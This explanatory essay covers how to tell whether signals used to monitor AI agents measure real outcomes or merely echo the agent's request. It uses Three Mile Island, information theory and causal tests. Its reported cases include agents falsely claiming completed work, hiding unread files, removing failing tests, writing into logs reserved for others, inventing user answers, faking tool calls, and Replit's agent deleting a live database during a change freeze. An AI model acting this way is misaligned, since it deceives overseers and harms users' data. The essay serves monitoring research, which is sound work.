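# Monitoring AI agents: which signals measure what happened and which repeat what was requested

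## What monitoring signals are and what they can report

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a database, a payment service or a web browser. Monitoring an agent means using records to judge whether it completed the task properly. These records include the agent's own messages, the replies its tools return, the logs of the software around it, and data from outside systems such as a bank or an operating system. Some records depend on what happened, while others derive from what the agent requested or believed and would be the same whatever happened. The two kinds can look identical on a dashboard. Operators of industrial machinery faced this problem long before AI agents existed.

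### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, raising the pressure until a relief valve opened, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

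The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a second line that the operators had opened because they thought the reactor held too much water. Much of the core was uncovered and badly damaged.

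The light was added to the control room because the relief valve at the same reactor had stuck open about a year earlier. Yet it showed only that a signal to close the valve had gone out, and nothing linked it to the valve's actual position. The Commission counted nine earlier occasions on which relief valves had stuck open at plants from the same manufacturer.

Other instruments did respond to the leak. The pipe leading away from the valve ran hot. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings around 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F; one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The crew discounted the heat because the pipe usually ran warm from a slight leak and a valve that had opened briefly would leave some heat. At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building, and four minutes later a safety disc on the overfilled drain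 tank burst. Pressure in the cooling system had also fallen sharply. The President's Commission found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed these other indications, though it also blamed their training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident.

One gauge misled the crew even though it was working correctly. It showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, so the operators concluded that the system had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. The level was rising because steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank, which made it a poor guide to how much water was over the core.

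### How a tool-using agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that runs its tool calls and passes back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together.

For example, a customer might tell an online shop's customer-service agent, which can issue refunds, that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The harness gives the model this message, the shop's instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then writes text that may include a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to send it, such as `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40)`. This call is the request, and no money has moved yet. The harness detects the call, sends it to the payment service, and adds whatever comes back to the model's text as a tool result.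 The model continues from this longer text with either another call or a closing message to the customer. The transcript is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results.

The model's only information about the refund is therefore the text that the harness passed to it. If the payment service replies "submitted", the model has no other information about the refund's status unless it makes another call. For this reason, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A transcript may end with a message that a flight has been booked, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

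The refund leaves many signals. The transcript contains the model's written reasoning, the request, the service's reply and the final message to the customer. The agent probably also sets the support ticket to "resolved", and the harness writes a trace of which calls ran and how long they took. The refund also leaves records that the agent has less influence over: the payment processor's entry, the shop's ledger and, some days later, a line on the customer's bank statement.

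### The chain from plan to report

A successful refund has five stages. The model plans to refund the $40 and sends a request. The payment service returns an acknowledgement, a reply confirming that it has received or accepted the request. The money then moves, which is the effect, and the agent reports to the customer. Each stage normally leads to the next, but any of these links can fail on its own, so evidence of one stage does not prove that the others happened.

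An agent can plan an action but never request it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which compares what a task requires with the model's internal signals and what the software runs, calls this a missed tool call. For example, an agent reasons that a refund is due, never calls the refund tool, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The plan is correct and the message reads well. A request can also differ from the plan. If the model enters a refund amount of 4 instead of 40, the service will accept the call, pay out $4 and confirm it, and every later stage will look normal.

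An agent can receive the same acknowledgement whether or not the operation it requested took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this in twelve kinds of task that change a record, such as issuing a refund. The first call of the key operation returned a status such as "submitted" or "pending", with a note that the result was not yet confirmed. Each task had two versions with identical replies, one in which the operation had taken effect and one in which it had not. Fifteen open-weight models completed 70 of 180 runs with ordinary, unambiguous replies, 67 of 180 with the vague reply when the operation had worked, and 14 of 180 with the vague reply when it had not. Every task offered a way to look up the true state, but in 235 of the 310 runs in which the vague reply appeared, the agent neither looked it up successfully nor retried the operation successfully.

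These fifteen models were not the strongest available, and three completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks even under ordinary conditions, so the absolute rates probably do not carry over to better models. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models, several of them at the frontier, in a simulated set of services and graded them against a hidden ledger of what the services had done. After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked before trying again. When the first request had worked and only the reply was lost, they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. The two studies' results may differ partly because a timeout suggests that something went wrong, while "submitted" does not.

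A timeout is the opposite case, where the agent receives no acknowledgement and can't tell whether the request took effect. The service may never have run the request, it may have run it but the reply was lost, or the request may still be on its way. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) starts from the same situation, where a request may have taken effect externally without returning a usable acknowledgement. An agent that gives up after a timeout may tell the customer that the refund failed when the money has gone out.

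An acknowledgement can be true and still leave out part of what happened. In some of Li's runs, the network delivered a single request twice, but the agent saw one ordinary success and no error. The frontier models ended up with a duplicated effect in 74% of those runs. Whether a refund can be duplicated this way depends on the payment service. The simulated refund tool in Li's study is safe to repeat, but in *AGIBenchmark*, retrying without checking the first attempt can pay the customer twice.

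The problem with acknowledgements predates AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, by Saltzer, Reed and Clark, uses delivery acknowledgement as an example of a function that may be of little value when a network's lower layers provide it. A receipt showing that a message reached the target machine is of limited use to an application that needs to know whether the machine acted on it.

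Finally, an agent's report can differ from its actual effect on the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise. The book treats these false successes as failures of self-monitoring, because the agents never checked their claims against the system's actual state. People make many such checks out of habit, but someone has to build them into an agent.

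### World state, measurement and echo

It is not always obvious which fact would show whether a refund happened. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) models a merchant with four systems that each keep a record of every order: the payment processor, the ledger, the order-management software and the bank feed. Messages between them arrive late, twice or not at all, so their records can disagree for minutes at a time even when each system responds correctly to the messages it has received. If a settlement message arrives twice, the processor's record stays the same because the payment is already marked "settled", but the ledger posts the money twice. A payment submitted ninety seconds ago may not yet have an outcome to query. Sharma's cases mostly concern taking payments rather than refunding them, but refunds pass through the same kinds of system.

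The world state is the set of facts outside the agent that a task should change or leave alone, such as a database row, a file or a delivered payment. In the kettle example, the relevant fact might be that the processor has settled exactly one refund of $40 against order 1182. The number of refunds matters because a final balance may not show the transactions that led to it. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice.

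A measurement is a signal that would have been different if the world had been different, even with the same request. An echo depends only on the agent's request, plan or belief, not on what happened in the world. At Three Mile Island, the temperature of the drain pipe was a measurement of the leak, because the pipe would have cooled if the same command had shut the valve properly. The valve's indicator light was an echo of the command, so it would have looked the same whether the valve was open or shut.

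Whether a signal is a measurement or an echo depends on which fact it is being used to check. The light did measure whether the power was on. The harness's record of the refund call measures whether the call went out, but it is an echo when used to check whether the money moved. The "resolved" status on the ticket describes only the ticket. Whether the service's reply measures the refund depends on when the service writes it and what information it uses. If the service writes the reply on receiving the request, before touching any account, the reply carries no information about the account, even if it looks official.

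None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. The valve light worked as it was wired to, and an agent that writes "your refund has been issued" after reading "submitted" may be giving its best guess. In Li's data, when two runs differed only in whether a timed-out request had gone through, the agents' first action afterwards was the same 87% of the time. Two runs of the same situation agreed no more often than that (82%). The agents had no access to the difference, so nothing they wrote at that moment could have conveyed it. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect. At least where the network had caused the duplication and returned a normal success reply, it is hard to see how they could have known. Some agents may also deceive, but a report is poor evidence about a fact the agent never observed, whether or not the report is sincere.

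Echoes are also right most of the time, because most requests succeed. The valve light would have been correct whenever the valve responded to the command, and a count of refund requests is usually close to the count of refunds. The weakness is easy to miss in normal operation because an echo is wrong only when something fails, which is when the monitor is needed.

A record of what the agent attempted lets an engineer reproduce a run or find the step where a value changed from 40 to 4. It can also settle questions that the final state cannot. In Anthropic's example of how to grade a refund task, one check confirms that the final state shows the refund as processed. Another uses the tool calls to check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. A bank statement would not show that the agent had skipped the identity check. Problems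 arise when people use the record of attempts in place of other evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found monitoring or traces clearly present in 37 and partly present in another 23. Readers could often identify the tools and the sequence of events, but knowing that an agent called an API, a service's interface for other programs, does not show who authorized the call or whether anybody independently checked the result.

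## How to test whether a signal measures the world

You can test whether a signal measures the world by keeping the request fixed, changing the world, and checking whether the signal changes. For the kettle refund, the agent sends the same call, `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40)`, in two runs. The money moves in the first run, but something stops it in the second, such as an empty merchant account. If the payment service replies "submitted" both times, the reply doesn't measure whether the money moved.

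Metrology and psychology use the same idea. The 2012 *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines an instrument's sensitivity as the change in its reading divided by the corresponding change in the quantity measured. An echo has a sensitivity of zero. The vocabulary uses "blank indication" for the reading from a sample that should contain none of the quantity, and the run with the blocked payment is such a blank. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) calls a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. The paper contrasts this with theories of validity based on correlation, a distinction that also matters for agents.

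Two runs are enough only if the signal behaves the same way every time. Many signals catch only some failures, so measuring how much a signal reveals takes many runs.

### Information, given the request

Let R be the request, W the world state (here, whether the refund happened) and S the signal. Entropy, written H, expresses uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no fact with probability p, it is

H(W) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

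A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If 950 of 1,000 identical refund requests take effect, the entropy of the outcome is 0.286 bits. That is low because anyone who guesses "it worked" will usually be right.

*A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains mutual information with the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message over a noisy telephone line. Bob is uncertain about the message before he hears anything and usually less uncertain afterwards. The average drop in his uncertainty is the mutual information between what Alice sent and what Bob heard. In the refund case, the world state takes the place of Alice's message and the monitor that of Bob.

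Conditional mutual information does the same sum separately for each request and then averages the results, weighting each request by how often it occurs:

I(S;W|R) = H(W|R) − H(W|S,R)

The first term is the uncertainty about the refund given only the request, and the second is the uncertainty given both the request and the signal. S is a pure echo about W if I(S;W|R) = 0.

A signal that only repeats the request can score very well if the test doesn't condition on the request. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 support tickets and requests a refund on 500 of them. Of those refunds, 475 go through, and no money moves on any other ticket. A log line that records only whether the agent requested a refund carries about 0.85 bits of information about whether money moved, out of a possible 1.00. But among the 500 tickets with a request, the log line is the same for the 475 refunds that worked and the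 25 that failed, so it carries no information about which ones worked.

Conditioning can also reveal information that the overall figure doesn't show. A nightly job might compare each request with the ledger and print "match" or "mismatch". A mismatch could mean that a refund is missing or that the shop paid one nobody requested, so on its own it may be weak evidence of whether money moved. Someone who also knows the request can tell from the mismatch whether it did. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives an abstract version in which an output depends on whether two independent coin tosses agree. Changing one coin doesn't affect the output's overall statistics, but it flips the output if the other coin stays the same.

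The closest published use of this measure for monitoring AI is *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which compares an ideal monitor that reads a model's prompt and written reasoning with one that reads only the prompt. The paper proves that reading the reasoning improves accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the reasoning provides about the property of interest, given the prompt. If I is zero, reading the reasoning does not improve accuracy. The property in the paper is a feature of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. The bound does not depend on what the variables stand for, but applying it to a request, a tool's reply and a bank account is an inference that the paper's experiments did not test.

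Some related papers address different questions. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) monitors deployed agents by measuring how much information their observations and actions together share with outcomes. A dependable link between action and outcome raises that score, but conditioning on the request removes this effect. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that a monitoring signal may reveal the state of the world, the agent's hidden action, its private characteristics or a mixture. This is close to the distinction between measurements and echoes, but sorting an agent's signals by conditional information is again an inference from the theory.

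### Three signals for a thousand refunds

This example compares three signals across 1,000 identical refund requests, of which 950 take effect and 50 fail. The first signal is a reply that always reads "success". The second is a reply that returns an error for 30 of the 50 failures and "success" in every other case. The third is a read-back, a separate check of the account afterwards, which finds 941 of the 950 refunds and wrongly shows 5 of the 50 failures as done.

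| Signal | Accuracy | Failures caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Information at a 5% failure rate | Information at a 50% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" | 95.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Error in 30 failures | 98.0% | 30 | 0 | 0.15 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Read-back | 98.6% | 45 | 9 | 0.21 bits | 0.72 bits |

The constant reply leaves the uncertainty at 0.286 bits, so it carries no information. With the second reply, every error is a real failure, so an error leaves no uncertainty. The 970 "success" replies include 20 failures, a 2.1% chance of failure, which has an entropy of 0.145 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.97 × 0.145, or about 0.14 bits, so the reply removes about 0.15 bits. The read-back returns "done" 946 times, wrongly in 5 cases, and "not done" 54 times, wrongly in 9. It leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so it removes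 about 0.21 bits.

Later processing of a reply cannot increase these figures. If the agent turns the second reply into a message for the customer, and a dashboard turns that message into a green tick, the tick carries at most 0.15 bits about the refund. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) states the general rule, called the data processing inequality, that if C depends on A only through B, then C carries no more information about A than B does.

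### The base-rate trap

The three signals have similar accuracy. The constant reply is 95% accurate without using any information from the account, and the read-back, which catches 45 more failures, is less than four points more accurate. A noisier check that caught the same 45 failures but raised 100 false alarms would be 89.5% accurate, so a team that ranked signals by accuracy would place it below the constant reply, which catches no failures.

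*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes the same problem for language models that grade other models' work. When one outcome is much more common, as in many safety evaluations, a grader can score well by always predicting it. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of successes and the share of failures that a signal gets right. By this measure, the constant reply scores 50%, the error reply 80% and the read-back 94.5%. Model graders tend to resemble the constant reply. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that they recognize correct answers well but catch few wrong ones.

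Spot checks can easily miss a signal that only repeats the request. If a payment tool always replies "success" and 1 request in 20 fails, someone who compares 20 randomly chosen replies with the bank statement has a 36% chance of finding all 20 correct. If only 1 request in 200 fails, 100 checks will find no error 61% of the time. A more reliable payment service produces longer runs of correct replies, but those runs reflect the service's reliability, not the signal's.

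This becomes a problem when the failure rate changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyzes a grader that marks a share q₁ of correct answers as correct and a share q₀ of incorrect answers as incorrect. If the true success rate is θ, the grader will on average report a rate of q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Suppose an outage cuts the refund success rate from 95% to 50%. By this formula, the reported rate would be 55% for the read-back, 70% for the error reply and 100% for the constant reply. An engineer who knows q₁ and q₀ can recover the true rate from the first two by solving the formula for θ. This requires dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is zero for the constant reply, so no correction can recover the true rate from it.

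The information measure also depends on the base rate. If all 1,000 refunds succeed, there is no uncertainty to remove, so every signal scores 0 bits, even a perfect read-back. One fix is to keep each signal's error rates but recompute the information as if successes and failures were equally common, which gives the table's last column. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) describes this substitution, and *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) extends it to any input distribution chosen in advance. Janzing and colleagues considered a related measure, the most information a link could carry under any mix of inputs, but preferred the observed mix because it reflects the changes that occur often and because rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Sparse data is a problem for agents too, since 50 failures are few to estimate from. The preference for frequent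 changes probably does not apply, because an operator installs a monitor to catch rare failures.

### Why errors often reveal more than successes

In the second signal, the chance that a refund failed is 5% before the reply, 100% after an error and 2.1% after a "success". The 30 errors make up 3% of the replies but provide almost nine-tenths of the signal's information about whether refunds failed.

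Part of the reason is that success was already likely, so a success reply can't raise its probability much. The other part is that programs often return "success" by default when nothing has interrupted them, but usually return an error only when some component has detected a problem. A success reply is stronger evidence when it depends on a real check. After the read-back returns "done", for example, the chance of failure is 0.5%.

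A timeout, however, can occur whether or not the refund went through, as in Li's experiments, so it may barely change the odds that the money moved. Other errors only echo the request. If the service rejects any refund above a fixed limit, it will reject the same request every time without checking the account. The error would correctly indicate that no money moved, but only because the request was over the limit.

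### Correlation without cause

A signal can have a positive score even when the world did not cause it. Suppose the payment service acknowledges each refund request before attempting the refund, and heavy load both slows the reply and makes refunds fail. Of 1,000 identical requests, 100 arrive in busy periods and get slow replies, and 40 of those refunds fail. The other 900 get fast replies, and 10 fail. Latency, the time the reply takes, then carries about 0.11 bits of information about whether the refund succeeded. But the refund's outcome cannot have affected the latency, because the service sent the reply first.

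Balanced accuracy does not detect this. A monitor that treats slow replies as failures has a balanced accuracy of 87%, compared with 80% for one that uses the error reply. But if an engineer blocked a payment during a quiet hour, the reply would still be fast. If the company bought more servers, the slow replies would disappear and the monitor would miss the remaining failures. Ay and Polani (2006) point out in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* that parts of a system can share information because of a common past, without any information flowing between them.

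The stronger form of the test therefore replaces observing the world state with setting it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(W = w) for an outside intervention that forces W to take the value w. S measures W if, for some request r, there are two world states w and w′ such that

P(S | do(R = r), do(W = w)) ≠ P(S | do(R = r), do(W = w′))

For a yes-or-no signal, the size of the difference is the average causal effect. If deliberately caused failures behave like natural ones, the effect of a failed refund on the chance of an alarm is 0.60 for the error reply, 0.89 for the read-back and 0 for latency. Ay and Polani also define an "information flow", which has the form of conditional mutual information but uses the probabilities that result from interventions. Neither work concerns agents, so this version of the test also applies their theory to a new case.

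Interventions also correct the opposite mistake, which is to miss a causal link that exists. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two components copy the same coin toss and a third copies the first of them. Given the second component, the first and third share no information in the observed data, because all three values always match. But changing the first by intervention changes the third, and the information flow between them is a full bit. Similarly, if every refund request succeeds, nobody can tell from the records whether the read-back works or always returns "success" until someone makes a refund fail.

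The result can depend on how the refund fails. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, concluded that any measure of influence depends heavily on the type of intervention. The reply might report an error when the account is closed but not when a database silently drops the payment. The intervention also has to affect the signal only through the fact being tested, which here is whether the refund went through. Unplugging the payment service stops both the refund and the reply, so a missing reply would not show that the service reports failed refunds. Causing such failures safely in a live pipeline is also difficult.

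Some philosophers would object that this standard is too strict. *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008) argues that Cohen and Meskin's theory, which defines information by what would have happened otherwise, fails to recognize genuine cases of information transmission. Latency arguably illustrates the concern, since a slow reply raises the chance of failure from 5% to 40%. That gives an operator good reason to investigate, but latency is a poor basis for telling a customer that the refund went through, because its link to the refund lasts only as long as load remains the main cause of failure.

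### One signal, several questions

Latency fails the test for refunds but passes it for server load. Metrologists would say it lacks selectivity as a measure of refunds, because a different quantity determines its value.

An exit code measures how a process ended, which is often confused with whether the task was done. When a program ends, it passes the operating system a number, by convention 0 for success and anything else for an error. Suppose an agent runs a script that should write a file called `orders.csv`. If the disk is full, the script might catch the error, print a warning and end normally with exit code 0, without having written the file. The script could also write the whole file and then crash while closing its database connection, which would give an exit code of 1 even though the file is fine.

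How much a script's exit code reveals about the file depends on how the script handles write errors. If the script exits with an error after every failed write, the exit code may be nearly as good as checking for the file. If it ignores all write errors, the exit code only repeats what was requested of the file. Adding `|| true` to the end of a shell command makes the combined command return 0 whatever the script did, so the exit code no longer shows even whether the script succeeded. An agent might add this only to stop a harmless warning from halting its work.

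Looking for the file measures only whether a file of that name exists at that moment. If yesterday's run left an `orders.csv` behind, the check will succeed whether or not today's script wrote anything. Checking the modification time would catch the old file, but not a new one that contains only a header row. OIML's vocabulary calls the quantity to be measured the "measurand" and requires its description to include the relevant state and components. For the export, the description might be that `orders.csv` exists, was last modified after the command started and contains one row for each of the day's orders. The command can return an exit code of 0 even if any of these conditions fails.

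## Reports, status fields and logs written by the agent

An agent's closing message, the status it sets on a ticket, its task list, its log file and its written reasoning all come from the model that did the work. They are good evidence of what the agent told people and fair evidence of what it believed or planned. The model's only information about a refund, for example, comes from its tool results, so these records can't show anything about the money that those results didn't.

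### Checking a report against the transcript and against the world

Checking an agent's report against its transcript can give the opposite answer from checking the work itself. If a coding agent tells a programmer that all the tests pass, the transcript shows whether the agent ran them and what came back, but the programmer has to run them again to see whether they pass. The report may be true even if the agent never ran the tests, because the code may be fine. It will be false, even if the agent copied the result faithfully, when the agent's command skipped half of the tests and some of those fail.

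An agent overclaims when it reports work that the transcript shows it did not do. A false success is a report of success that conflicts with the state of the world. In some of Li's runs with a duplicated request, the agent's report was a false success but not an overclaim, because it matched the single success reply in the transcript.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, write the transcript check as an inequality. Let φ_exec be 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 if it does not. Let φ_report be 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The report overstates the work when

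φ_exec < φ_report

An honest report of failure counts as faithful because φ_exec and φ_report are both 0. Replacing φ_exec with the world state W gives the test for a false success, W < φ_report. An agent's transcript may not contain enough information to determine W.

The transcript check needs no access to the bank or the database, so researchers can run it on thousands of stored sessions. But it can't catch an agent that faithfully repeats a misleading reply.

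### Status fields, task lists and activity logs

The agent sets the refund ticket's status to "resolved" by calling the ticket system, so the status doesn't show whether the refund was paid. A dashboard that counts resolved tickets counts these calls. The status would show that the refund was paid if the ticket closed only when the payment processor recorded a settlement, so an auditor needs to know which program sets it.

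A ticked task list can also misreport what an agent did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study published by the research organization Transluce, describes a session in which an agent had to update a set of integration tests. Its summary ticked "Integration Tests Converted" and listed 16 converted tests in one file, but just before that, the agent had noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test from the set. In another session from the study, a coordinating agent noticed that a subagent (a second agent to which it had given part of the work) had failed. It made the changes itself and then improperly marked the work as a success.

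Task lists show at least one version of what the agent planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found 535 coding sessions in which the agent had both filled in a structured task list and described its plans in prose. The two overlapped little, with an average F1 of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agents typically wrote the list early, using the terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after reading the code. An agent can therefore mark items on its list as complete while following a different plan.

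An activity log is more objective than a report or status field if the harness writes an entry each time a call runs. If the agent writes the log, it is only another file the agent has edited, even though its timestamped entries make it look more objective. Transluce found agents writing entries in execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit.

One of Transluce's cases shows that an agent's records can agree with each other and still be wrong. A planning workflow required the agent to interview the user and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty answer. After each call, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice. It saved these choices in the file, committed the file to the project and presented a summary of a dozen decisions. The user then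 asked where the answers had come from. The reasoning, file and summary matched because they all repeated the answers the agent had invented, and only the empty tool results showed that the user had given none.

### Claims of complete work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark of long but feasible tasks. In each of its five scenarios, an agent has to review a folder of files. Its task is to write a planning brief from a software team's backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, check a cloud configuration, or decide whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files fit within each model's context window. The prompts ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review and don't pressure it to hide anything.

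Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. To measure what each agent had read, a program counted a file as touched if a tool result, including one returned to a subagent, contained at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the folder. Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

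A model judge then compared the list of untouched files with what the agent had delivered. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or did not disclose that it had left files unread, and Smyth and colleagues call both outcomes misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Each scenario contained between one and four planted defects, so the benchmark could show how the unread files affected the user.

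| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Gap admitted | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Gap not disclosed | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Complete review falsely claimed | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had entered their context and 1.8% when they had not, so the misses came mostly from not reading the code rather than from the false claim. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

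These counts also show that a claim of completeness is weak evidence on such tasks. If all 366 complete runs had ended with the claim, the claim would have been true in 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. Someone who had not read the report would have put the chance of a complete review at 32%.

Requiring agents to use subagents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents more often touched every file when subagents were required. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent misled the user in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

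One possible cause is training that rewards the appearance of completion. A grader that reads only the final report rewards a convincing false claim as much as a true one, so the reward has the same flaw as the valve light at Three Mile Island. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its earlier model o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change but still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

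AI developers now track agents' false reports of success too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. Both companies have since released newer models, so these cards are not evidence about their current ones.

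The benchmark's rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues built large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. Transcripts can also be wrong about what happened, because agents can fake tool calls in them. Smyth and colleagues cite the independent evaluator METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Signed receipts from the tools are meant to prevent this.

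### What reports leave out

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence, because it has to leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's final message with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A model used to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone achieved an average F1 of 0.20.

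A report has to omit some actions, since one that covered them all would be as long as the log. It is more worrying that the share of actions omitted is a poor warning of trouble. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

The study also tested whether reports drift toward the original plan. It reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order, and |P| is the number of steps in P. The study defined divergence from the plan, and the report's lean toward it, as

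Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Lean = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so the divergence is 1/3. The report matches all three steps in the plan but only two in the log, so the lean is also 1/3.

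Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median lean was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the lean toward the plan increased with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, reports tended to be closer to the plan than to the log.

Part of this trend follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. The log then also contains anything the report shares with the plan, so the lean cannot be positive. The definitions do not force the positive values at high divergence, so these are better evidence of drift. They do not show whether the agent was misrepresenting its work or just using the plan as an outline for its summary.

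One of the study's measurements failed validation. When simple matching rules could not link a claim to the log, a model judged whether any action supported it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of these verdicts by hand without seeing the model's answers. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while they accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They kept the one-in-eleven figure because a lenient model would credit reports with too many actions.

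The hand-checked claims included "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had only searched through test files, and "Created PR #117" where no command had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code). The agent may have believed both claims. The transcript shows only that it had not run the tests or created the pull request.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of the work rather than counting actions, which gives a trivial file read the same weight as a serious failure. Agents worked on 37 software repairs in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model used the full record to write questions about matters such as failures, progress and risks. A model then answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the agent's reports so far, 73.6% from everything visible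 in the terminal and 92.7% from the full record.

The gap was still 34.8 points at the end in 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix. In one repair to the web framework Django, the agent found that a password change could cause a server error for some custom user accounts, but its progress reports did not convey the condition. More often, reports mentioned a matter but gave too little detail, and two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the missing information to this. Rewriting the reports at about the same length, with access to the full record, raised accuracy by about eight points. Models wrote and answered the questions and did most of the grading, although there was a similar gap in a separate set of steps run with a different model.

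When the researchers asked a copy of the agent the questions directly, it answered 93.6% of them correctly. A supervisor can therefore learn much more by asking than by waiting for a report, but only about what is in the agent's context.

An agent's report can be unreliable when the agent lacks the information it needs to answer, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

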